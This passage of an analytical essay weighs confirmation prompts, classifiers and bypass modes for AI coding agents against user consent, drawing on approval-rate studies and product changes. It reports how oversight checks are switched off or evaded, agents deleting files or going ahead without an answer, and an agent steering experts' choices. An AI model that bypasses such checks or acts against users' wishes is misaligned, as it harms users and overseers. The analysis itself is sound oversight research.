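Medical consent also gives the body a special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a doctor who examines a man's testicles without his consent with one who looks at a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Both may be looking for cancer, and neither disrupts the patient's plans, yet the first seriously wrongs him and the second may not wrong him at all. Deleting a file doesn't invade anyone's body. Some files are very private or precious, but money could often make up for the loss of a week's code. Most computer work therefore doesn't need consent rules as strict as those designed to protect people's bodies.

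The stakes also vary differently for agents than in medicine. Medicine adjusts its consent requirements to the procedure, so a blood test needs almost no formality while surgery needs a proper discussion. According to the encyclopedia, robust consent matters more when an intervention is risky, private or likely to change someone's life, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and no supervision. Hospital staff usually know beforehand which kind of procedure they are about to perform, but an agent acting under one waiver can, within an hour, issue the same delete command on a cache, the only pictures of a dead parent and the records that keep a small business running.

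The encyclopedia mentions a proposal by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, to arrange interventions on a ladder from less to more intrusive and ask for stronger consent for the more intrusive ones. A similar ladder would suit agents better than a single switch. A user might make one general choice to waive questions about anything she could restore, and a separate choice to waive questions about permanent losses. The ladder would have to be short, because an agent may act hundreds of times in an evening, while a patient has few operations in a lifetime.

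### Rights that nobody can sign away

The law refuses to enforce some waivers, however well informed they are. People can't sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may also be inalienable. The Common Rule forbids consent forms from waiving research participants' legal rights or releasing researchers from liability for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. American workers covered by the federal minimum wage can't agree to be paid less.

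Some of these rules protect a person's ability to make further choices, as in Mill's case of slavery. Others protect people who can't bargain, such as a sick person at a hospital door. If hospitals could demand a release, every patient would soon have signed one. The minimum wage also protects other workers, whose pay would fall if their competitors could accept less. The encyclopedia raises the worry that forcing people to keep a right may be paternalistic, even when the aim is to protect their autonomy.

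The rules against waiving liability or wages mostly stop a stronger party from taking something for its own benefit. A developer who turns off confirmations mainly saves her own time and can reverse her choice, so the usual reasons for refusing to enforce a waiver hardly apply to her, and they give little support for a confirmation that nobody can turn off. They apply better to other things a company might want her to give up. A user who accepts responsibility for an agent's ordinary mistakes has not obviously excused its maker for negligence. She should also always be able to stop a run, even if she once agreed that the agent could ignore her, just as a participant in a clinical trial can leave after consenting to join.

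## How well users judge the risk, and whether asking again helps

The soft check depends on two factual claims. The first is that people who waive confirmations often misjudge the danger. The second is that a question at the right moment would lead them to stop an action they don't want. There is more evidence on the second claim, because software can record how people answer questions but not how carefully they chose a setting. Much of that evidence comes from companies that sell coding agents.

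### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. By August its figure was 97 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) covers one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls and users approved 97.1 percent of those requests, so they rejected about one in 220 of all tool calls. In the same week, 13.4 percent of sessions began with a setting that trusts all tools and turns off permission requests.

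*Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, an article in Channel Insider, quotes Anthropic's view that many users are "clicking through reflexively rather than reviewing each command". The article adds that the high approval rate also suggests most requests are routine. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A user who approves 970 requests out of 1,000 may have read them all and found 30 she didn't want, or read none and refused 30 out of impatience. She may also have refused some because she wanted the same thing done another way.

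The people who matter most here also hardly affect the 97.1 percent, because someone who starts every session with all tools trusted never answers a question. The rise from 93 to 97 percent over five months doesn't show that Claude Code users became less careful. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or different people may have been using it.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

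To measure attention, researchers need a request whose right answer they already know. Anthropic published the results of such a study on 7 August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, describes the design. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. They did coding tasks in a dedicated environment and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

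Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89 percent). Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and refused 6 that it allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped the other 110. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6, or about 5 percent.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed level. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't explain all the missed commands.

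Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the classifier, so it had an interest in finding a large gap. The testers were working with files that weren't theirs, so they had nothing to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do real damage. A developer looking at the name of her own photo folder would probably be more attentive. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot. If the study used only a few different commands, it tested the classifier much less thoroughly than it tested the people.

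Simon Willison, a software developer, accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. It had a model score the harm in sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. According to ITmedia, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so these are not rates for ordinary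 use. The people who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

Help Net Security notes that Anthropic still recommends reviewing the agent's actions before high-risk changes, such as those to production systems. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. This is consistent with the tester study if careful review differs from clicking through requests, but the study measured only how people behave by default.

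### Experienced users and persuasive agents

People use full-auto more as they gain experience, which suggests that it doesn't mostly attract people who don't understand the risk. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 percent of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent.

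Experienced users also interrupt more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, says that people with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced people in around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still don't interrupt in about 91 percent of turns.

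This counts somewhat against the idea that people waive confirmations out of ignorance. However, people who had bad experiences may have quit before their 750th session, and users who had merely been lucky would also come to trust the agent more. Users may also interrupt to correct clumsy code rather than to prevent a disaster. Relying on interruptions also doesn't protect developers who leave the agent running overnight while they sleep.

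The agent itself may also influence the answer. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives a detailed account of the study. The researchers asked 61 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data whether a fictional advice programme for farms should expand. Fifty used Claude Code, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent.

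The task included four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers picked an option at random and told the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data. The analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6 percent when it agreed.

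Many of the analysts did not seem to notice. When explaining their choices, 77 percent reused the agent's arguments at least once, and only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, with 54 percent recommending expansion when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it didn't.

The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The study also covered only one task. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly points out that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their independence. Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent weren't making errors.

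In the disk-space case, one option is much worse for the developer. TecnoAndroid also describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions after seeing deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people managed without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

These studies are about advice rather than permission requests, but they are relevant to how a company should design a confirmation. If the agent writes the question, it may describe the photographs as an old, unused folder and mention how much space deleting them would free. A developer who would have refused might then say yes and think the decision was hers. Software outside the model could avoid this by stating the facts in fixed wording.

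### People who wrote their own rules

One possible remedy is to let users decide in advance which actions the agent must ask about. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

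Participants worked under one of three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided only on the ten actions that a model had selected for review, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

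The group that wrote rules stopped the least overreach, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for people who reviewed everything and 54 percent for people who reviewed the model's selection. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule writers and the people who reviewed everything was statistically reliable.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Those rules sent 199 overreach actions back to them, and they approved 133. Of the 29 people whose rules sent the timesheet deletion back to them, 17 approved it, compared with 12 of the 34 who reviewed every action.

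Some of these approvals contradicted answers the same participants had given about similar actions before the task. In the rule-writing group, participants were asked to decide on 56 overreach actions that matched an earlier answer of "never", and they approved 24 of them. They still reported feeling highly in control, as did people in the other groups.

Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, but participants weren't necessarily wrong to approve such actions. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad to get $12 travel insurance. The simulated day took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or files at risk. The comparison of approval rates is also weakened because people in the rule-writing group saw only the actions they had marked "ask", and those who strongly objected to an action may have marked it "never".

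The result still weakens the case for the soft check. A person who answers "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when she may be busier and the agent has a plausible reason for its proposed action. A developer who turns on full-auto has at least decided in advance, which most of Yan's participants avoided doing. If the product overrides that decision by asking her again, her new answer may be worse than her original one.

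### Fewer questions, better placed

Web browsers had this problem long before agents did, because for years they warned people about websites with faulty security certificates. Most of those sites were harmless, and many people learned to click past the warning, an effect psychologists call habituation. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and reported in 2015 that more people turned back, although they still didn't understand the warning well. Yan cites related research on phones, which found that people overlook or misunderstand the permissions that apps request. A warning can therefore change what people do without informing them. That is enough if the aim is only safety, but the purpose of a soft check is to find out what the user wants.

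Users seem to give some approval requests more thought than others. According to ITmedia, they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take single actions. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user cares about. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does show that they don't automatically approve every request.

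scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two threats in three, or roughly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The players had chosen to play a game about judging commands, so they were presumably looking for trouble. The game isn't a controlled study, and several of its commands were ambiguous because players couldn't see how the computer was set up. The contrast still suggests that a low catch rate reflects inattention more than inability.

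Asking less often may not be enough to get people's attention. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few requests. In Yan's study, people who were asked 10 questions approved slightly more overreach than people who were asked 18. If people do answer rare questions better, it may be because those questions contain new information.

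*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should ask the user to check its work. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Participants who found a bad result usually went back through the record to find the first mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. A check in the middle of a task takes time, but it limits how much work has to be redone. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time.

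They then had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, once with these intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 people (81 percent) preferred them.

The single check at the end is similar to full-auto, since a developer who leaves a job running overnight also sees only the finished work. But Zhou and colleagues' participants were there to answer, and they benefited from redoing less work rather than from avoiding permanent file loss. The benefit also depends on how often agents fail. The researchers cite success rates of 30 to 60 percent for older models on long tasks, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. One participant in the first study said "I'd rather do it myself" if she had to check every step.

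### What people say they will accept

People who prefer a check to no check may not accept one after switching checks off. The largest study of attitudes here doesn't settle this question either. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps and how they respond to different degrees of initiative. In a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios, people broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

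Public opinion is weak support for the soft check. People who dislike fully autonomous assistants are unlikely to turn on full-auto, so we can learn little from their views about the people who do. Mihale-Wilson varied how much initiative the assistant took, but didn't test how people react when they have waived confirmations and the assistant asks anyway, or whether they would feel differently about a question, a block and a silent omission. Even if a clear majority favoured the check, that wouldn't show it was fair to the minority who had refused it.

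### Poor review can also justify the waiver

A defender of the soft check must claim that users judge risk poorly, since otherwise there would be no reason to doubt the waiver, but also that they will judge it well enough when the agent asks. The tester study supports the first claim and weakens the second. A company that takes the study seriously might conclude that asking again is pointless and block the action instead. Blocking interferes more with the user, and it is the step that Conly's reasoning seemed to recommend.

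But the study also gives users a reason to waive confirmations. A developer who knows that she approves nearly everything loses little protection by turning them off, and she avoids interruptions. She may be judging her own attention accurately.

A user who approves a bad command in the middle of a session did not necessarily choose full-auto carelessly. She may have given that single decision as much thought as users seem to give to plans. None of these studies measured what people understood when they turned on full-auto, so the evidence that they misjudge that choice is mostly indirect.

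### When a question is worth its cost

How much a question helps depends on the action. Let *r* be the chance that the user catches an unwanted action when asked, *q* the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

*r* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

This resembles the inequality behind asymmetric paternalism, with one addition: a question helps only if the user answers it correctly.

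This example uses the tester study's value of 0.136 for *r*, and the other values are only illustrative. It assumes that the loss would take eight hours, or 480 minutes, to repair, and that the question takes half a minute to read and answer. If one action in 1,000 is unwanted, asking saves an average of 0.136 × 0.001 × 480, or about 0.07 minutes, which is much less than the half minute it takes. If one in 100 is unwanted, asking saves about 0.65 minutes and is just worthwhile. Over 1,000 questions at the lower risk, the user would spend 500 minutes reading and answering to avoid about 65 minutes of repair work.

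If the question instead stalls an overnight run and delays her by 180 minutes, the expected savings are still 0.07 and 0.65 minutes, so asking loses far more time than it saves. Even if the action were certainly unwanted, asking users who catch 13.6 percent of such actions would save only about 65 minutes on average.

The table shows how likely it must be that an action is unwanted for asking to be worthwhile, given the catch rates found in different settings. The loss is 480 minutes in every case.

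| Who answered | Share caught | Risk needed if asking costs half a minute | Risk needed if asking costs 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2.1% | Never worthwhile |
| All coding testers | 13.6% | 0.8% | Never worthwhile |
| People who reviewed every action in the simulated day | 60% | 0.17% | 63% |
| Players of the approval game | 67% | 0.16% | 56% |

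These catch rates come from very different tasks, so the table can't predict what a particular user will do. It does show why the user's presence at her desk matters so much. If she is at her keyboard and attentive, a question is worthwhile once the risk that the action is unwanted reaches about one in 600. If the question would stall the night's work, the agent should ask even an attentive user only when the action is more likely than not to be unwanted.

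The size of the loss matters just as much. Suppose the developer would give 200 hours of work to get her photographs back. *L* is then 12,000 minutes, and at the testers' catch rate, a half-minute question saves more time than it takes, on average, even if the risk is only one in 1,000. Stalling the run would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 11 percent. A company can't know this value, but it can reasonably assume that the only copy of a file is worth more than a cache.

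The calculation leaves out the effect of earlier questions on later ones, so it misses that an unnecessary question can make the user less safe. If a long run of routine requests lowers the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent, then with *q* at 0.01 and *L* at 480 minutes, each later question about a risky action loses about 0.58 minutes of expected protection. That is more than the half-minute it takes to answer.

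### What a block saves and what it costs

A block doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it can stop actions she wanted. Let *b* be the share of unwanted actions it stops, *f* the share of wanted actions it stops by mistake, and *w* the cost of each mistake. A block is worthwhile when

*b* × *q* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *q*) × *w*.

In the tester study, *b* was 0.89. Anthropic reported in March that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which gives *f*. With *L* at 480 minutes and one action in 1,000 unwanted, the block prevents about 0.43 minutes of loss per action. If each wrongful block wastes five minutes (an invented figure), wrongful blocks waste only 0.02 minutes per action. The block is clearly better than asking the user, which takes more time than it saves at this risk.

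The result changes at the lower risk if each wrongful block ruins an overnight job and loses 180 minutes. Wrongful blocks then lose an average of about 0.72 minutes per action, and blocking does more harm than good. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way after a wrongful block. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without an interface, nobody can answer, so auto mode ends the run.

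A stricter classifier isn't necessarily better. Auto mode first applies a fast filter, which alone would wrongly block 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. If each mistake wasted five minutes, that would average about 0.42 minutes per action, nearly as much time as the block saves. So Anthropic has a slower second stage recheck whatever the filter flags, although this lets through more dangerous actions.

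These figures come from different sets of actions, and the classifier may do worse in practice. It stopped a somewhat smaller share of the overeager actions described earlier, often because it misjudged what the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the risk was not. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier does not check some file edits. But even a classifier that caught only half the unwanted actions would catch more than three times as many as the testers did.

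The comparison favours a selective block. A fixed rule against deleting any folder without a backup would also stop everyone who wanted the deletion. If getting round the rule takes them five minutes, the rule is worthwhile only when more than about 1 percent of such deletions are unwanted. If it takes 180 minutes, the threshold is about 27 percent.

A company can also use a classifier to decide when to ask. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is unwanted, and that the classifier flags 89 percent of those and 0.4 percent of the rest. About 18 percent of flagged actions would then be unwanted. A half-minute question about a flagged action would save about 12 minutes on average, even if users caught unwanted actions only as often as the testers did, because the classifier removes most of the pointless questions.

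Kiro's new review mode works partly this way. Giri and Raina report that, of the actions the reviewing model checked in a week of internal use, it handled roughly 97 percent without asking the user, sent about 2 percent to the user and blocked under 1 percent. They don't report how many of those decisions were right.

Blocking a flagged action saves more time than asking the user about it, unless a wrongful block wastes more than an hour and a half. If users answered these questions as well as Yan's participants answered theirs, blocking would be better only if a wrongful block wasted less than about 43 minutes. The calculation therefore supports blocking most strongly when users don't read the questions and can easily undo a wrongful block.

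But lost time is only part of what is at stake. A user who can delete the photographs by hand in a minute may still mind very much that the software refused.

The soft check would set the deletion aside until morning, which avoids both the stall and the final refusal. If dealing with it then takes her two minutes (again an invented figure), waiting is worthwhile when the risk is above about 3 percent, even at the testers' catch rate. A flagged deletion, at 18 percent, would be well above that threshold.

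## Which checks current agents keep, and who can remove them

Claude Code already handles some deletions much as the soft check would. It asks first, and if nobody answers, it denies the command and continues the job. But in bypassPermissions, its most permissive mode, it usually wouldn't ask before deleting the developer's photographs. In that mode, it decides whether to ask based on the folder's location on disk, and most people keep their photographs in locations that don't trigger a prompt.

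### What is left in the most permissive mode

Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions only for isolated environments such as containers. The software enforces this only on Linux and macOS, where it will not start in this mode for a user with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. Other users can run the mode on an ordinary laptop once they have accepted responsibility in the one-time dialog. An organisation can also record that acceptance in its own settings, so an employee may use the mode without seeing the dialog.

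Edits, commands and network requests then run at once. In September 2026, Anthropic listed the actions that no mode approves automatically:

- tools for which the user has written an "ask" rule;
- tools connected to outside services, if her organisation has set them to ask;
- tools that need an answer to work, including the one the agent uses to put its own questions to the user;
- commands that would delete a critical path, such as the home directory;
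- certain messages between the user's own sessions;
- reads outside the working folders, if someone has turned on a setting that blocks them.

Several of these checks come from somebody's instructions. For example, an agent may ask before it pushes code because the developer wrote a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic added the deletion prompt, and the user gets it whether she wants it or not.

Critical paths include the top of the disk, the folders directly below it, the home directory, and the folder the agent is working in together with its parents. Suppose the developer keeps her photographs in a Pictures folder inside her home directory, and the agent is working in a project folder elsewhere. A command to delete Pictures runs without a confirmation prompt because the folder isn't one of these locations. If she keeps the photographs in a top-level folder on an external drive, the software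 prompts her for confirmation, because it has a separate rule for mounted drives. Neither rule depends on whether the files are backed up or how much she values them.

The check covers only two deletion commands, rm and rmdir. Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of them and that other commands can delete the same locations. It suits its stated purpose of guarding against model error but gives a user's files very little general protection.

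On Windows, if the agent tries to use PowerShell's deletion command on the home directory or a system folder, the software blocks it in every mode without asking the user. Other users are asked to confirm, so a Linux user who wants to erase her home directory can approve the command, while a Windows user must run it herself. The difference probably comes from how engineers built the two checks, since Windows users' decisions deserve as much respect as anyone else's.

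The agent's question tool still works in bypassPermissions mode, so an agent that finds photographs with no backup can stop and ask. In that mode, whether the developer hears about the Pictures folder before the agent deletes it depends almost entirely on the model's judgment.

### How the checks changed during 2026

In March, Anthropic made the bypass mode prompt the user before the agent wrote to folders such as .git, which holds a project's history, and .claude, which holds the agent's configuration. RoboRhythms traces the change to version 2.1.78. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompts were meant to prevent accidental damage to both folders. One user complained on GitHub under the title "bypass permissions now broken in all interfaces".

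In April, a developer writing on Zenn (2026), a Japanese site for technical articles, described losing three hours to the new prompts before discovering that bypass mode no longer bypassed everything. He also found that auto mode could avoid the prompts because its classifier may approve writes to protected folders, so the supposedly stricter mode allowed more in this case. His complaint was about predictability, and it would apply even if the prompts were a good idea.

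The prompts lasted about six weeks. On 1 May, Matins (2026), a daily summary of software changes, reported that bypass mode no longer prompted users before writes to these folders or to shell configuration files, only before catastrophic deletions. In June, Anthropic (2026) added more files that can run code to the protected list and required prompts for them even in the mode that approves edits automatically, but exempted bypassPermissions. The company still treated these files as risky, but left the decision to people who had chosen the most permissive mode.

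Anthropic kept the deletion prompt in May but later changed what happens when nobody answers it. According to Anthropic, since 23 September the software has denied the command after two minutes without an answer and given a hint about how to rewrite it, so that unattended sessions can continue. A user who wants more time to think can press any key to stop the countdown. After three unanswered prompts in a session, the software denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

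This is a clear improvement for the sleeping developer, who loses one deletion instead of the night's work. On 22 October, however, Anthropic extended the idea to its desktop app and the VS Code editor by removing the question there, so the software denies the command immediately. This keeps runs going for absent users, but users at the screen can no longer choose whether to allow the command. In VS Code, they can restore the question by setting a variable before starting the program, if they know the variable exists.

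By late November, Anthropic's documentation described a way to turn off the deletion prompt. The user starts the program with an environment variable set whose name contains the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". A project's settings files can't set the variable, so downloading someone else's code won't turn the prompt off. The program prints a line at startup confirming that the variable is in effect. The September list of actions that no mode approves did not include this exception.

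On 3 November, Anthropic added another check, a question that appeared before the agent sent the user's account email address to the network. Only six days later, it replaced the question with a block on a much narrower set of commands, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop.

The same release weakened a check that users write for themselves. Since October, Claude Code has accepted "mods", add-ons that can change how the program behaves. From 9 November, a mod's tool calls raise no prompt, even if the user has written an "ask" rule for them. "Deny" rules still apply to mods. A developer who wrote an "ask" rule for deletions because she gets careless at night would need to change it to a "deny" rule to prevent a mod from deleting something without asking her.

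Rizzo and Whitman predicted that mild paternalism expands, but Claude Code has mostly moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic removed one set of prompts, made another optional and narrowed a third. It has also tended to replace prompts with denials that let the run continue. In March, Claude Code's classifier ended an unattended run after too many blocks, but by November the agent kept working without the blocked action. This saves time, but software now settles more of these cases without a person. The evidence covers one product over less than a year, in a market where users can switch to a rival with fewer prompts.

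### Permissions that auto mode suspends

Auto mode can take away permissions that the user has already granted. Claude Code users can write "allow" rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. The software checks these rules before it runs the classifier. If auto mode kept a rule that allowed every shell command, nearly everything would bypass the classifier, and auto mode would not protect users who had that rule.

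Anthropic deals with this by dropping the broadest permission rules when a session enters auto mode. These include rules that let the agent run any shell command, run any program in a language such as Python, or start further agents. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. The software restores the dropped rules when the user leaves auto mode.

Suppose the developer allowed all shell commands and later turned on auto mode to get fewer interruptions. The auto mode classifier may now block some commands that used to run freely. If she understood that auto mode means review by a classifier, she has accepted this, because her old rule would otherwise let every shell command skip the review. She can also add routine actions to a separate list that the classifier uses.

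It is harder to say that she consented if she never chose auto mode. On 28 September, Anthropic made it the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, wherever no other mode is configured. If a user deliberately wrote a broad rule but never set a starting mode, an update may now start her sessions in auto mode, which suspends that rule. Telling her at startup which of her rules are suspended would take one line on the screen.

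Users make the final decision about blocked actions. They can approve many of them from a list of recent blocks. For those the classifier won't clear, Anthropic tells users to leave auto mode and answer the ordinary permission prompt.

### The agent that stopped waiting

In July 2026, users of Claude Code objected to the opposite behaviour, in which the agent went ahead without their answer. The agent has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, such as which of two designs she prefers, and it had always waited for a reply. After a release on 1 July, if the user didn't respond within 60 seconds, the agent noted that she had stepped away and continued on its best judgment (Alders 2026, *Claude Code*).

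Anthropic had not mentioned the change in its release notes. Someone reported it on GitHub the next day, and another user found a variable that turned it off and posted it in the thread. The report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. On 3 July, a new version restored the old behaviour. Alders had Claude compile most of this timeline and advises readers to verify anything they rely on, but Anthropic confirmed in its release note that automatic continuation is available only to users who opt in.

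Thariq, the engineer responsible, apologised on the discussion site Hacker News and wrote that he should have made the change opt-in and listed it in the changelog. Many users had told him that these questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and feedback inside Anthropic was good. He said he had not designed the question tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat it as one.

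Users confirmed both parts of that account. One said they sometimes left a job to run for hours and returned to find that the agent had stopped early on to ask a question. Another called the question a last defense against prompt injection, because it gives the user the final say. *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes the 60 seconds as "the window I'm allowed to think before the agent decides on my behalf".

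The engineer was trying to solve the problem that leads people to use full-auto, but many of the users who objected had left the questions on and arranged their work around being asked. Their complaint is nearly the same as the one about the folder prompts in March, although those prompts added a check and this override removed one. In both cases, a company changed who decides, and users found out when their work went wrong.

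The deletion prompt also has a countdown, but it doesn't seem to have drawn protests on the same scale. Much of the difference comes from how the software treats silence. If the developer is asleep when the agent asks to delete her home directory, treating her silence as a no leaves everything in place. Treating it as permission for the agent to use its own judgment lets the agent do something she might have forbidden. That hardly matters when the question is about the colour of a button, but a wrong choice about which database to migrate could do her far more harm than losing a night's work.

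Users can now turn on the timer if they want it. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) lists limits of one, five or ten minutes, with "never" as the default. When time runs out, the software submits whatever option the user has selected, or none, and does not substitute the one the agent recommends. A developer who sets a ten-minute limit before going to bed has decided what happens if she doesn't respond, which answers the objection people raised in July.

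OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that Codex can set a time limit on a question it asks while planning, after which the surrounding software may resolve the question without the user. He suggests telling Codex to omit the limit, or installing a small script that strips it from each question. At the end of July, users who wanted Codex to wait therefore needed a workaround.

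### How other agents divide the decision

Codex relies more on a sandbox than on prompts. In documentation from March 2026, OpenAI recommends that in a folder with version history, Codex start with permission to change files inside the folder and ask when it needs to go further. In other folders, it recommends starting with read-only access. Photo folders seldom have version history, so by default Codex could only read the developer's pictures.

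At the other extreme, a Codex user can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals. Revdoku's *Claude Code YOLO Mode* lists the two options for doing this, one containing the word "danger" and the other "never". OpenAI calls the combination "yolo" for short. Codex also lets administrators rule out particular sandbox and approval settings for their staff. According to OpenAI, the Enterprise plan includes role-based access control, which lets an organisation give different people different permissions.

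Auto-review falls between the extremes, with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. OpenAI illustrates it with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI calls the figures illustrative, and they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

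Kiro, whose approval rates appeared earlier, has a setting that trusts every tool and a mode in which a model reviews actions. In late 2025, the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described a mode called Run Everything and separate switches that protect against automatic file deletion and changes outside the project. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude operate a web browser, normally checks with the user before acting on a site. When Claude Code controls the browser in bypass mode, it skips this per-site check.

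| Agent and most permissive setting | What it still asks about or blocks | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Deletions of critical paths; actions covered by the user's or the organisation's own rules | The user can turn off the deletion prompt in a terminal. An administrator can forbid the mode. |
| Codex, full access with approvals set to "never" | No approval requests for commands | The user can choose a stricter setting. An administrator can rule out this one. |
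| Cursor, Run Everything (late 2025) | Whatever the separate protections cover | The user can switch the protections on or off. An enterprise administrator can override her choice. |
| Kiro, all tools trusted | No permission requests | The user can choose review by a model instead. |
| Claude in Chrome, run from Claude Code in bypass mode | No check for each site | The user can choose a stricter mode. An organisation can set a policy for the extension. |

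In all five agents, the user can reach a setting with few or no questions unless an employer blocks it. None of their developers appears to follow Conly in keeping a broad confirmation that no user can remove. They differ in what they offer users who want to keep more checks. A sandbox has an advantage over prompts because it limits what the agent can touch without requiring anyone to judge whether the user means what she says. If the Pictures folder is outside the sandbox, the agent can't delete it by mistake, but the user can still delete it herself. However, a sandbox takes time to set up, and legitimate tasks fail when they need something outside it.

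### What the developers tell their models

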